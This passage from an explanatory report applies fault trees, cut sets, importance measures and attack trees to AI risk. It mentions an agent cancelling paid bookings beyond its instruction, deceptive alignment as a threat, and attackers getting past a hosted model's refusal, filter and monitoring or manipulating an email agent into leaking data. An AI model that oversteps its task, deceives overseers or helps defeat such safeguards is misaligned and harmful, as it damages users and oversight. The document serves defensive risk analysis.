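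In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. He did not give new figures for the premises, but modest increases would be enough to reach 10 percent. For example, credences of 0.74, 0.91, 0.46, 0.74, 0.46 and 0.95 multiply to 0.10, and each is at most 11 percentage points above his original figure.

Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false. For example, somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in row 2. He also sees reasons the product could be too high. The whole story feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discusses it with are already worried about AI.

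### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four barriers:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
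- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so this is an AND gate. The paper counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction and looks a few thousand years ahead, so its results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several imaginary people. In the table, each number for a barrier is the probability that it succeeds if the barriers before it have failed:

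| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4788 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6561 |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for any one barrier differ by a factor of only nine. Someone who gives each barrier a 5 to 25 percent chance of success would get a probability of destruction between 32 and 81 percent.

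These inputs are illustrative rather than measured. Cappelen and colleagues use them to argue that a low estimate requires a lot of confidence. If the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight must have a combined chance of at least 75 percent to keep the danger under 5 percent. That reasoning depends on the list of barriers being complete. A fifth barrier with a 50 percent chance of success would halve every result in the last column, and Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst could add "other survival stories".

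The barriers also interact in a way that the fixed order does not capture. In a scenario from the same paper, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. The success of oversight in 2030 makes the cultural plateau less likely, even though the plateau comes before oversight in the calculation. To include this possibility, an analyst would need separate branches for worlds with and without an early accident.

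### A bow-tie with numbers

A preprint posted in June 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, assigns probabilities to a bow-tie diagram for loss of control. The left side shows six threats, including recursive self-improvement, deceptive alignment and malicious misuse. Each has a base probability and two or three barriers. Deceptive alignment, for instance, has a base probability of 0.2, and its barriers fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45. Multiplying these four probabilities gives 0.027 for this path, and the six paths add up to about 0.124. The analysis then assigns each input a range and samples from those ranges 1,000 times. The median probability of loss of control by 2070 is 12.8 percent, with 90 percent of the results between 11.3 and 14.4 percent.

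The interval is narrow because the simulation draws each input independently, so high values for some inputs cancel low values for others. Its narrowness does not reflect real knowledge. If every input took its lowest allowed value, the total would be about 4 percent, and if every input took its highest, about 30 percent. In the preprint's own sensitivity test, moving only the six base probabilities to their lowest or highest values gives 8.2 or 17.9 percent, a range that extends outside the interval.

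The inputs are also weak. The preprint takes them from published expert opinion, but acknowledges that for many barriers no source states the figure. It cites Carlsmith's 40 percent in support of a 45 percent failure rate for alignment techniques, but his number is the probability he assigns to safe systems being much harder to build. The preprint then presents its agreement with expert estimates as support for the result, which is circular because many of the inputs came from the same experts.

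The right side of the diagram shows six consequences with severities from 7 to 10. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a 10-point scale if control is lost, and concludes that mitigation works well in most scenarios. But its formula has already multiplied the severity by the probability of losing control, which is 0.128. Dividing 1.85 by 0.128 gives about 14, which is off the scale because the six consequences are not exclusive branches. Their probabilities after loss of control add up to about 1.6, whereas the probabilities of an event tree's paths must add up to 1. The low score is therefore not evidence that mitigation works.

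### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some writers distrust long chains even with better inputs. The main example in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) comes from the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, which made his overall chance 1.6 percent. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the remaining two, while his chance on prediction markets was 74 percent.

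Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People multiply probabilities that are not conditional on the earlier stages, they treat optional steps as necessary, and they avoid numbers near 0 or 1. In the same post, he advises against reasoning this way at all. One election is too little evidence for such a general rule, but the effect of each mistake is easy to check with arithmetic.

Reluctance to give high probabilities matters more as a chain gets longer. Suppose every stage has a probability of 0.9 and a cautious assessor writes 0.8. With six stages, the estimate for the whole chain falls from 0.53 to 0.26. With twelve, it falls from 0.28 to 0.07. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that the market's figure of about 75 percent implied roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of surviving the convention. Those numbers would have sounded overconfident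 on their own.

Failing to condition can cause a larger error. Suppose someone thinks the pessimist and the strong optimist in the survival table are equally likely to be right. Each barrier, considered alone, then has a 50 percent chance of failing, and multiplying gives a 6.25 percent chance that all four fail. The correct answer is the average of the pessimist's and the optimist's results, (0.6561 + 0.0001) / 2, or about 33 percent. The first barrier's failure is evidence that the pessimist is right, so the probabilities of failure should rise along the chain, from 0.5 to 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90.

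Leaving out routes also lowers the estimate. If routes outside Carlsmith's chain carried an independent 3 percent risk, his 5 percent would become about 8 percent. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proves a related result for a mathematical model of catastrophic losses from AI, in which omitting processes biases both the average loss and its variance. But adding routes can inflate the estimate, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a probability of 0.5 percent, the total is 5 percent, but an assessor who is unwilling to assign any route less than 2 percent will arrive at 20 percent or more.

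The multiplication is still correct as long as each probability is conditional on the stages before it. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the odds of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example of the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method. Carlsmith replies that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide conditions that still have to hold. Someone who guesses 30 percent for Carlsmith's conclusion is committed to an average of about 0.82 for each of his six premises. If they also accept Carlsmith's 0.65 for the first premise, the other five must average 0.86. Writing out the chain lets others judge whether those numbers are believable.

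The chain itself may also be wrong, and that matters most when the answer is very small. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes this point about risk reports in general. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the report's argument is sound, the report gives only the probability of X given A. The full probability is:

**P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)**

The strong optimist puts the risk at 0.0001. If there is a 1 percent chance that the four-barrier argument is flawed, and the risk is 5 percent in that case, the total risk is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0006. This is about six times the optimist's figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

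The company can measure some of the conditional probabilities for the hosted model. It should test the filter on harmful answers that refusal training has let through, and test account monitoring on attackers who have got past both. Suppose the filter misses 30% of those answers and monitoring acts too late for 40% of those attackers. The hosted route then succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.012 instead of 0.002. With the unprotected copy included, about 13 attempts in 1,000 succeed instead of 3, even though the safeguards and the shape of the tree are unchanged.

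## Minimal cut sets and the ranking of safeguards

The company that provides the hosted model has to decide which safeguard to work on first, whether 3 or 13 in 1,000 misuse attempts succeed. To inform such a decision, fault tree analysts reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets and then calculate how much each basic event contributes to the probability of the top event.

### From a tree to its cut sets

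A long-established algorithm called MOCUS starts at the top event and keeps replacing each gate with its inputs. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, sets the work out as a table in which each row is a candidate cut set. The inputs of an AND gate go into the same row, because all of them must occur. The inputs of an OR gate go into separate rows, because any one is enough. For the hosted model, this takes two replacements:

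```
Top event         misuse attempt succeeds

Replace the OR    attack through the hosted model succeeds
                  W

Replace the AND   R, F, M
                  W
```

The minimal cut sets are therefore {R, F, M} and {W}. If the analyst splits the filter's failure into "filter offline" (F₁) and "classifier passes the answer" (F₂), {R, F, M} becomes two sets, {R, F₁, M} and {R, F₂, M}.

The rows need simplifying when one event appears in several places in the tree. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses the example of Utrecht's "fish doorbell". An underwater camera films fish waiting at a lock, and members of the public ring a virtual bell to alert the operator, who can also watch the video directly. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails (E), or if the public (P) and the operator (O) both fail to act. An analyst could also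 draw this as an AND gate above two OR gates, "E or P" and "E or O". MOCUS then produces the rows {E, E}, {E, O}, {P, E} and {P, O}. An event that appears twice in a row counts once, so {E, E} becomes {E}. A row that contains every event in another row is redundant, so {E, O} and {P, E} are removed because they contain E, leaving {E} and {P, O} as the minimal cut sets.

The number of minimal cut sets can grow quickly. In Jahanian's example, an industrial safety system has two ways of detecting a hazard and two valves to contain it. One detection path fails if any of three components fails, and the other if either of two fails, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of failures that disable detection. The failure of both valves is the seventh cut set. A tree with ten OR gates of ten inputs each under one AND gate would have 10¹⁰ cut sets.

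For large trees, analysts can use a binary decision diagram. Each node splits on whether one basic event occurs, and each route ends in 1 if the top event occurs and in 0 if it doesn't. Storing identical branches only once can keep the diagram small. Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022) explain in *BDDs Strike Back* that the events that occur along a route to 1 always form a cut set, but not always a minimal one. If the hosted model's events come in the order R, F, M, W, the routes to 1 give {R, F, M}, {R, F, W}, {R, W} and {W}. An algorithm removes the two surplus sets by comparing the branches at each node. If a combination causes the top event without the node's event, the algorithm removes that combination from the branch where the node's event occurs.

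When even this takes too long, a computer can generate the cut sets from smallest to largest and stop early, as *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) describes. Stopping early is reasonable for reactor parts that rarely fail, since five such failures together are extremely improbable. It is riskier for AI safeguards that fail often. Five safeguards that each fail half the time all fail together 3 percent of the time, about 30 times the probability of W. Even in the hosted model, the cut set with three events is twice as probable as the cut set with one.

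### From cut sets to a probability

If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its events' probabilities. The rare-event approximation simply adds the cut sets:

**P(top event) ≈ P(C₁) + P(C₂) + … + P(Cₘ)**

For the hosted model, this gives 0.003. The sum is never too low, since its only error is double-counting. The exact formula subtracts the probability of every pair of cut sets occurring together, adds back every triple, and so on with alternating signs:

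**P(top event) = Σ P(Cᵢ) − Σ P(Cᵢ and Cⱼ) + Σ P(Cᵢ and Cⱼ and Cₖ) − …**

With two cut sets, the analyst subtracts the probability of only one pair, which gives the hosted model's exact 0.002998. Jahanian's seven cut sets would need 127 terms. A decision diagram avoids this calculation because its routes are mutually exclusive, so the analyst can add their probabilities without correction.

Jahanian also describes an intermediate bound by Esary and Proschan, which treats the cut sets as independent inputs to an OR gate. It is exact when the cut sets share no events. Splitting the filter's failure into F₁ and F₂ breaks this condition, because {R, F₁, M} and {R, F₂, M} share R and M. The bound then gives 0.003047 and the plain sum 0.00305, while the exact answer is still 0.002998.

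These errors are trivial, but they would matter in an AI catastrophe tree with large probabilities. Suppose each of the ten failures under one of ASI-PATH's approaches to goal safety had an independent probability of 0.1. Adding the probabilities would give 1.0, or certain failure, instead of the correct 0.65.

### Path sets

Cut sets list the ways a system can fail. *BFL* (2022) defines a minimal path set as a smallest set of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not happen. An analyst can find the path sets by replacing every AND gate with an OR gate and vice versa, then running the usual cut-set algorithm on the result.

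The hosted model has three minimal path sets: {R, W}, {F, W} and {M, W}. The attempt fails if the attacker has no unprotected copy of the model and at least one of refusal, filtering and monitoring works. Because W is in every path set, improving those three safeguards cannot protect the company if its model files leak.

A path set is also the least a developer has to prove to rule out the top event. DeepMind's safety case treated stealth and situational awareness as two separate path sets, while the reviewers' objection implies a single path set containing both.

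### Four measures of importance

Let Q be the probability of the top event, Q₁ its probability if a given basic event is certain, and Q₀ its probability if that event is impossible. Three common measures compare these numbers, and the fourth uses the cut sets:

- Birnbaum importance is Q₁ − Q₀, the difference the event makes to the top event's probability.
- Risk achievement worth (RAW) is Q₁ / Q, the factor by which the risk rises if the event is certain.
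- Risk reduction worth (RRW) is Q / Q₀, the factor by which the risk falls if the event is impossible.
- Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that at least one cut set containing the event occurs, divided by Q.

Take R, the failure to refuse. If the model never refuses, the hosted route succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and including the unprotected copy gives Q₁ = 1 − (0.98 × 0.999) = 0.02098. If the model always refuses, only the unprotected copy remains, so Q₀ = 0.001. The same steps for the other events give:

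| Basic event | Q₁ | Q₀ | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | RAW | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: model fails to refuse | 0.02098 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.67 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| F: output filter misses | 0.02098 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.67 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| M: monitoring acts too late | 0.01099 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| W: attacker holds a copy | 1 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 334 | 1.5 |

W is by far the most important event by RAW and Birnbaum importance, but the least important by Fussell-Vesely importance and RRW. The rankings differ because W is rare but has no safeguard behind it. It contributes only a third of today's risk because few attackers have a copy, but if every attacker had one, every attempt would succeed.

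RAW helps the company decide which safeguards it must not lose. If the filter goes offline for a day, about 21 in 1,000 attempts succeed that day, compared with about 11 if monitoring goes offline. The company might therefore suspend the service while the filter is offline but keep it running while monitoring is. Monitoring has a lower RAW partly because it is already the weakest safeguard, so a low RAW does not mean that a safeguard works well. Losing monitoring multiplies the risk from the hosted route by five, while losing refusal or the filter multiplies it by ten.

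RRW and Fussell-Vesely importance help analysts decide what to improve. They nearly always give the same ranking, because when probabilities are small, Fussell-Vesely importance is close to 1 − 1/RRW. R, F and M tie because they belong to the same cut set, and making any one of them impossible would remove the hosted route. In Jahanian's safety system, the pair of valves accounts for about 95 percent of the failure probability. Valve faults stay hidden until the yearly test. Testing every six months would roughly halve each valve's probability of being faulty and cut the system's failure probability from about 4.5 to 1.3 in 100,000.

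Birnbaum importance measures how much a small absolute change in one event's probability changes the overall probability, so it helps in deciding which estimates to refine. It equals the probability that the outcome depends on that event, given how everything else turns out. R decides the outcome when the filter misses, monitoring is late and the attacker has no copy, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.999 = 0.01998. If the company's estimate for R is too low by 0.001, its overall estimate is too low by about 0.00002. The same error in W would make the overall estimate too low by about 0.001, a third of the total.

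Halving F lowers the overall probability by about 0.001, while halving W lowers it by only about 0.0005, despite W's high Birnbaum importance. Fussell-Vesely importance is the better guide here because it compares the effects of equal proportional reductions.

### Counting the cut sets of ASI-PATH

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities to ASI-PATH, so these measures can't be calculated for it. Its cut sets can still be counted by multiplying the number of ways each of the six conditions can occur. Conditions 1, 5 and 6 (superintelligence is possible, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it) are each a single event. There are seven routes to a seed AI: five for AI of a new design, one for whole brain emulation and one catch-all.

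Containment has six takeoff failures and two failures of superintelligence containment. Under the AND gate that fits the rest of the model, one of each must occur, which gives 6 × 2 = 12 combinations. Under an OR gate, any one of the 8 failures would defeat containment. Goal safety has three approaches with ten possible failures each. If one successful approach is enough, goal safety fails only when all three do, which can happen in 10³ = 1,000 ways. If all three approaches are needed, any one of the 30 failures defeats it.

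ASI-PATH has 7 × 12 × 1,000 = 84,000 minimal cut sets with AND gates in both places, and 7 × 8 × 30 = 1,680 with OR gates in both. Barrett and Baum's alternative model of goal safety reduces the last factor to between 1 and 5, depending on its two uncertain gates, which brings the total to between 56 and 420. The simpler tree in their book chapter has 2 minimal cut sets, one for each way of building a superintelligence.

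These numbers depend on how finely the authors divided each condition and on which gates they chose, so none of them measures danger. Some of the combinations hardly make sense. For example, one pairs a hard takeoff with a coding error in training during that takeoff, but a hard takeoff leaves no time for training.

The path sets are more informative. The version with 84,000 cut sets has only 11 minimal path sets. Three each consist of a single condition being false, such as superintelligence being impossible. Three more block every route to a seed AI and differ only in which step of brain emulation they stop. One prevents all six kinds of takeoff, and three each make one approach to goal safety work without any of its ten failures. The last requires only that developers use superintelligence containment and that the AI does not escape from it. It is the shortest path set that relies on people's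 actions, but not necessarily the easiest to achieve.

Ranking the six conditions themselves is less useful. Baum and colleagues join them with AND gates, so they form a single cut set and each has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1. Risk achievement worth (RAW) does rank them, but only by putting the least probable condition first. Jackson and colleagues complain more broadly that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use for prioritising mitigations.

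### Why did it fail?

Cut sets list what could go wrong, but after an incident, investigators want to know which of the failures that occurred caused it. Caltais and colleagues answer this by applying the theory of actual causality to fault trees. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed this theory, in which one tests a suspected cause by changing it in a model of the system and checking whether the outcome changes. It has three versions, known as the original, updated and modified definitions.

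Suppose the fish doorbell's electricity and public both fail, but the operator is alert. The lock stays shut, and the only minimal cut set that has occurred is {E}. Under the original definition, whether the public's failure is a cause depends on how the analyst drew the tree, because the definition generally requires a chain of events that all occurred, leading from the suspected cause to the top event. In the ordinary tree, the chain passes through "nobody raises the alert", which did not occur, so the public's failure is not a cause. In the version with two OR gates, the chain passes through "E or P", which did occur, so the public's failure is a cause.

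The updated definition rejects the public's failure in both trees. The lock would have opened if the electricity had worked, since the operator was alert. The modified definition ignores the shape of the tree altogether. A cause is a smallest set of failures whose removal would have prevented the top event, given everything else that happened. If all three failures occur, the causes are {E, P} and {E, O}. (Caltais and colleagues' own worked example gives {P, O}, but this must be a slip, because the electricity failure alone keeps the lock shut.)

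Caltais and colleagues argue that it is useful for a tree's shape to affect the verdict, because an intermediate event may have causes that the analyst missed. But the modified definition seems safer for assigning blame after an AI incident, since nobody can change its verdict by redrawing the same logic. A computer can also check a proposed cause quickly under the modified definition, whereas the same problem is NP-complete under the other two, so no known method is fast for every large tree.

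Cut sets give a simpler test when no event or gate feeds into more than one place in the tree, as in the hosted model. Under both the original and updated definitions, a single failure is then a cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal cut set whose events all occurred. Suppose the hosted model fails to refuse an attacker, the filter blocks the answer, and the attacker switches to a stolen copy. {W} is the only minimal cut set whose events all occurred, so the failure to refuse did not cause the harm. An incident report that listed every failed safeguard as a cause would wrongly include it.

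If instead all three safeguards fail and the attacker also holds a copy, the modified definition gives {R, W}, {F, W} and {M, W}, which are the hosted model's path sets. Preventing the attacker's success would have required both keeping the copy from him and making one safeguard work.

### What the rankings leave out

None of the four measures includes cost. Barrett and Baum recommend comparing options by how much risk they remove per dollar. Suppose halving the filter's miss rate costs $2 million and halving the chance that an attacker holds a copy costs $200,000. The filter upgrade prevents about 1 success per 1,000 attempts and the security upgrade about 0.5, so the security upgrade prevents five times as many per dollar, despite W's lower Fussell-Vesely importance. A stricter filter may also block more of the harmless answers that customers want.

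The measures also hold every other probability fixed while one changes. That is reasonable for a valve, but an attacker who faces a better filter may look for a stolen copy of the model instead, so an RRW of 3.0 for the filter is a best case.

Errors in the tree can also change the ranking. Suppose the company left out a route in which an attacker persuades an employee to grant unfiltered access, and this route has a probability of 0.002. Including it adds a third cut set and raises the overall probability to about 0.005. The Fussell-Vesely importance of R, F and M falls from 0.67 to 0.40, the same as that of the omitted route. Before the correction, a perfect filter appeared to cut the risk by a factor of 3, but the true factor is about 1.7.

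Wrong assumptions about independence have a similar effect. Touzet and colleagues note that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between events. With the conditional probabilities from the company's tests, the hosted route succeeds with probability 0.012, and its share of the total risk rises from 67 to 92 percent. The cut set {R, F, M} may also overstate the number of separate failures needed, because one disguise could defeat both refusal and the filter, leaving only monitoring.

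## Attack trees and attack-defence trees for AI misuse

The hosted model's fault tree assigns a probability of 0.001 to an attacker having an unprotected copy, whatever the company does to its filter. Fixed probabilities are reasonable for valve failures, but an attacker who sees that one route is blocked can take another. Attack trees use the same AND and OR gates as fault trees, but they describe an attacker's choices instead of a system's failures.

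### Goals and actions

Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) puts an attacker's goal at the root and the ways of achieving it below. The main example is opening a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for a faulty installation, so an OR gate joins these four methods. Eavesdropping on the combination needs an AND gate, because the owner has to say it and the burglar has to hear it. The leaves are actions that the analyst doesn't break down further.

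An action has properties that a component failure lacks, such as a cost, a required skill and a risk of arrest. Its probability of success applies only if somebody attempts it. An analyst can therefore work out that the cheapest way into a safe costs $20,000 without knowing whether anyone will pay that much. Schneier says that depends on the attacker. Organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and may accept prison, while bored graduate students rarely resort to bribery or blackmail.

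### Calculating from the leaves up

To turn the hosted-model example into an attack tree, the analyst rewrites each basic event as something the attacker does. "Output filter misses" becomes "get past the filter", and "attacker holds a copy" becomes "obtain a copy". The gates stay the same. The table keeps the earlier probabilities and adds invented costs, times and skill levels from 1 to 5:

| | Cost | Skill | Days | Probability of success |
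|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get past refusal | $1,000 | 2 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Get past the filter | $1,000 | 3 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Finish before monitoring acts | $500 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| **Hosted route (AND)** | $2,500 | 3 | 12 | 0.002 |
| Obtain a copy | $50,000 | 5 | 90 | 0.001 |
| **Goal (OR)** | $2,500 | 3 | 12 | 0.002 |

At the AND gate, the attacker pays for all three actions, so their costs add up, but he needs only enough skill for the hardest one. The times add up if he does the actions one after another, and the probabilities of success multiply if they are independent. At the OR gate, he takes whichever route is cheapest, easiest, fastest or most likely to work.

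Here the hosted route is the attacker's best option in every column. But if a copy cost only $1,000, the bottom row would combine a cost of $1,000 with a skill level of 3, and no single attack has both. To find the cheapest attack for someone with skill level 3, the analyst must first remove the attacks that require more skill and then compare costs. Schneier does the same when he looks for the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment.

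### What an attack tree means

Schneier did not define his trees formally, and other researchers criticised the ambiguity (Mantel and Probst, 2019). *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) supplied a definition that treats a tree as a list of possible attacks, called an attack suite. Its example, a tree of ways to get a free lunch, reduces to six attacks, one of which is to order a meal and run. Two trees are equivalent if they produce the same list, even if their branches differ. Unlike stage models, the list does not record the order of the actions in an attack.

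Each attack in an attack suite is a multiset, so the same action can appear more than once, whereas repeated events in a cut set count only once. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an attacker who must open three doors with one key. The number of doors matters to an analyst who wants to know how long the attack takes, but not to one who only wants to know whether it is possible.

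Mauw and Oostdijk also work out when a calculation from the leaves up gives the same answer as a calculation from the full list of attacks. The main condition is that the AND rule distributes over the OR rule:

**x AND (y OR z) = (x AND y) OR (x AND z)**

Minimum cost meets this condition. If x, y and z cost 5, 3 and 4, the left side is 5 + 3 = 8, and the right side is the smaller of 8 and 9, which is also 8. Minimum skill and the probability of the best single attack meet it too.

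The usual OR formula for independent events can give different probabilities for logically equivalent attack trees. If actions x, y and z each succeed independently with probability 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for "x and (y or z)", but 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375 for "(x and y) or (x and z)". The second figure is too high because it treats the two attacks as independent even though both depend on x. An analyst who assumes that attackers try every route therefore needs the exact methods for fault trees, such as binary decision diagrams.

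### Adding the defender

Kordy and colleagues add defence nodes to the attack tree. Any node can have one countermeasure beneath it, which can have several parts. The attacker can respond to the countermeasure, the defender can respond to that, and so on to any depth. In their data centre example, a security guard protects the building but also carries keys to every room, which gives attackers a reason to target the guard. Video cameras then protect the guard. The diagram shows that a safeguard can create new routes for attack as well as block old ones.

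The attacker's minimum cost follows the same pattern. In one of the paper's calculations, an attack needs two actions that cost 5 and 7, and overcoming the countermeasure costs 6, for a total of 18. If the attacker could not overcome the countermeasure, the cost would be infinite.

For the hosted model, refusal training, the filter and account monitoring become defence nodes, each with the attacker's countermeasure beneath it. If the company removes the filter, the attacker no longer has to pay to get past it, and the cost of the hosted route falls from $2,500 to $1,500.

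### An attacker who chooses his route

Suppose an attacker has three routes to his goal, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. His overall chance depends on how he uses them:

| | All routes open | Best route blocked |
|---|---|---|
| He takes the best open route | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| He tries all three independently | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| He picks one at random, unaware of any block | 0.20 | 0.10 |

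The standard OR gate gives the second row, 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.496, or about 0.50. It suits faults that arise independently, or an attacker who can try every route. The first row applies to an attacker who gets only one try and knows the odds. Blocking his best route cuts his chance by only a third, because he switches to the next best one. Improving the defences on the other two routes does not lower his chance while the best route stays open.

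Schneier shows the same substitution with costs. In his example, the cheapest way into a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the burglar can hire thugs to threaten the person instead.

For the same reason, the threefold cut in risk from a perfect filter on the hosted model was a best case. If closing the hosted route doubled the share of attackers who obtain a copy to 0.002, the filter would cut the risk by a factor of only 1.5.

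### Trees for attacks on AI systems

In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) apply attack trees to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands, browse the web and send messages. They imagine a developer who runs an online booking business and lets the agent handle customers' emails. They identify seven assets, nine harmful outcomes and four sources of threat: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. Each outcome requires two objectives, joined by an AND gate, such as manipulating the agent and getting data out.

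Each route gets a rating of low, moderate or high instead of a probability. An objective gets the rating of its easiest route, and an outcome gets the rating of its harder objective. Combining the outcome's rating with its severity gives a risk score from 1 to 9. The theft of customer records by a malicious customer scores 9. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access doesn't lower the score, because data can leave through channels outside the sandbox. Adding two more controls that cover those channels lowers it to 3.

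Rating a goal by its easiest route can understate the risk. If ten independent routes each have a 0.2 probability of success, an attacker who tries them all succeeds with probability 0.89. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that analysts also consider all feasible routes together. Under an AND gate, their rule can overstate the risk. If two independent objectives each have a 0.5 probability of success, the probability that both succeed is 0.25, but the rule would give 0.5. The ratings come from expert judgment.

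One of the trees has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the agent cancels paid ones too. The leaves are errors rather than choices, so this is really a fault tree. Its score is 6, and giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers the score to 3.

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) draw three attack-defence trees for a healthcare assistant built on a language model. The attackers' goals are to interfere with medical procedures, leak patient records and block access to them. The paper scores each leaf by finding a similar known software vulnerability and using its exploitability rating from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used standard. The rating, which can be at most 3.89, depends on how remotely an attacker can act, how complex the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand and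 whether a user must take some action.

On one path in the first tree, an attacker can start from any of five footholds, rated 3.89, 2.84, 2.84, 2.22 and 2.07. Strengthening only the easiest, rated 3.89, would leave the path's rating at 2.84, while strengthening all five lowers it to 1.62. Further protection at the next stage doesn't lower the path's rating again, because the path takes the rating of its harder stage.

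This scoring can make a defence look better than it is. Nagaraja and Bahsi set the complexity of the next step by a majority vote among the footholds and count a tie as high complexity. In their illustration with two footholds, strengthening one therefore makes the next step look harder, even though the attacker could use the other. They call the tie rule conservative, but it makes the system appear safer. The scoring also undervalues alerts and logs, which don't change the rating, so the hosted model's account monitoring might get no credit.

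Many of the paths score 7.5 out of 10 before the company adds any defences. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that the trees still show where each path is weak, and that the scores are mainly useful for comparing defences. They demonstrate the method on this one healthcare system. For applications where several AI agents work together, *ATAG* (2025) uses attack graphs instead of trees and tests them in case studies.

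### When AI helps the attacker

The AI system is the target in the OpenClaw and healthcare trees, but in a tree for AI misuse it is also one of the attacker's tools, and its help changes the leaf values. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a book extract on attack trees, notes that its example costs assume an attacker who hires other people, and that a skilled attacker's costs might be very different. A capable model could give an unskilled attacker some of the same advantage, which would change the value of every leaf that requires the skill.

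The scoring tables in *MATRA* show how one such change can affect every route to an outcome. Suppose a severe outcome can be reached only by routes that require high skill, and no safeguards block them. The risk score is 6 for an attacker with low capability. If AI raises the attacker's capability to moderate, every route becomes easier and the score rises to 9.

The gates determine how much the changes matter. If four actions under an AND gate each succeed with probability 0.3, all four succeed with probability 0.008. If AI doubles each probability to 0.6, the probability that all four succeed rises 16-fold, to 0.13. If the four actions were alternatives and the attacker chose one, the chance of success would only double.

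AI can also change which route is cheapest. Suppose an attacker can either bribe an employee for $20,000 or complete three technical tasks for $20,000 each. If AI cuts the cost of each task to $5,000, the technical route costs $15,000, which is less than the bribe. The cost of reaching the goal has fallen by only a quarter, but a company that spent its budget on preventing bribery has protected a route that is no longer the cheapest.

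Cheap automation can raise an attacker's overall chance of success by letting him try more routes, even if each route's chance stays the same. In the three-route example, an attacker who could previously afford only the best route could now try all three, which raises his chance from 0.30 to 0.50.

AI also adds leaves to attack trees. "Ask a model for help" is a new action, and the hosted model's safeguards belong beneath it. An agent that reads customers' emails is a new target. Adding an option under an OR gate can never make an attacker's best choice worse.

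An old tree may also lack routes that its analyst removed as too expensive. Schneier suggests ignoring attacks that cost more than $100,000 if the contents of the safe are worth only that much. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that an analyst can safely prune a tree using a cost limit like this one, since an attack within the limit cannot contain a step above it. But the proof applies to fixed costs, so if AI reduces the cost of a $300,000 attack to $60,000, the analyst has to return that attack to the tree.

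### Trees drafted by language models

Schneier recommends passing a tree to other people so that they can add attacks, possibly over several months. Language models could produce a first draft much faster. *SynAT* (2026) uses a language model to help build attack trees from developers' online discussions of security problems, and releases 1,354 trees.

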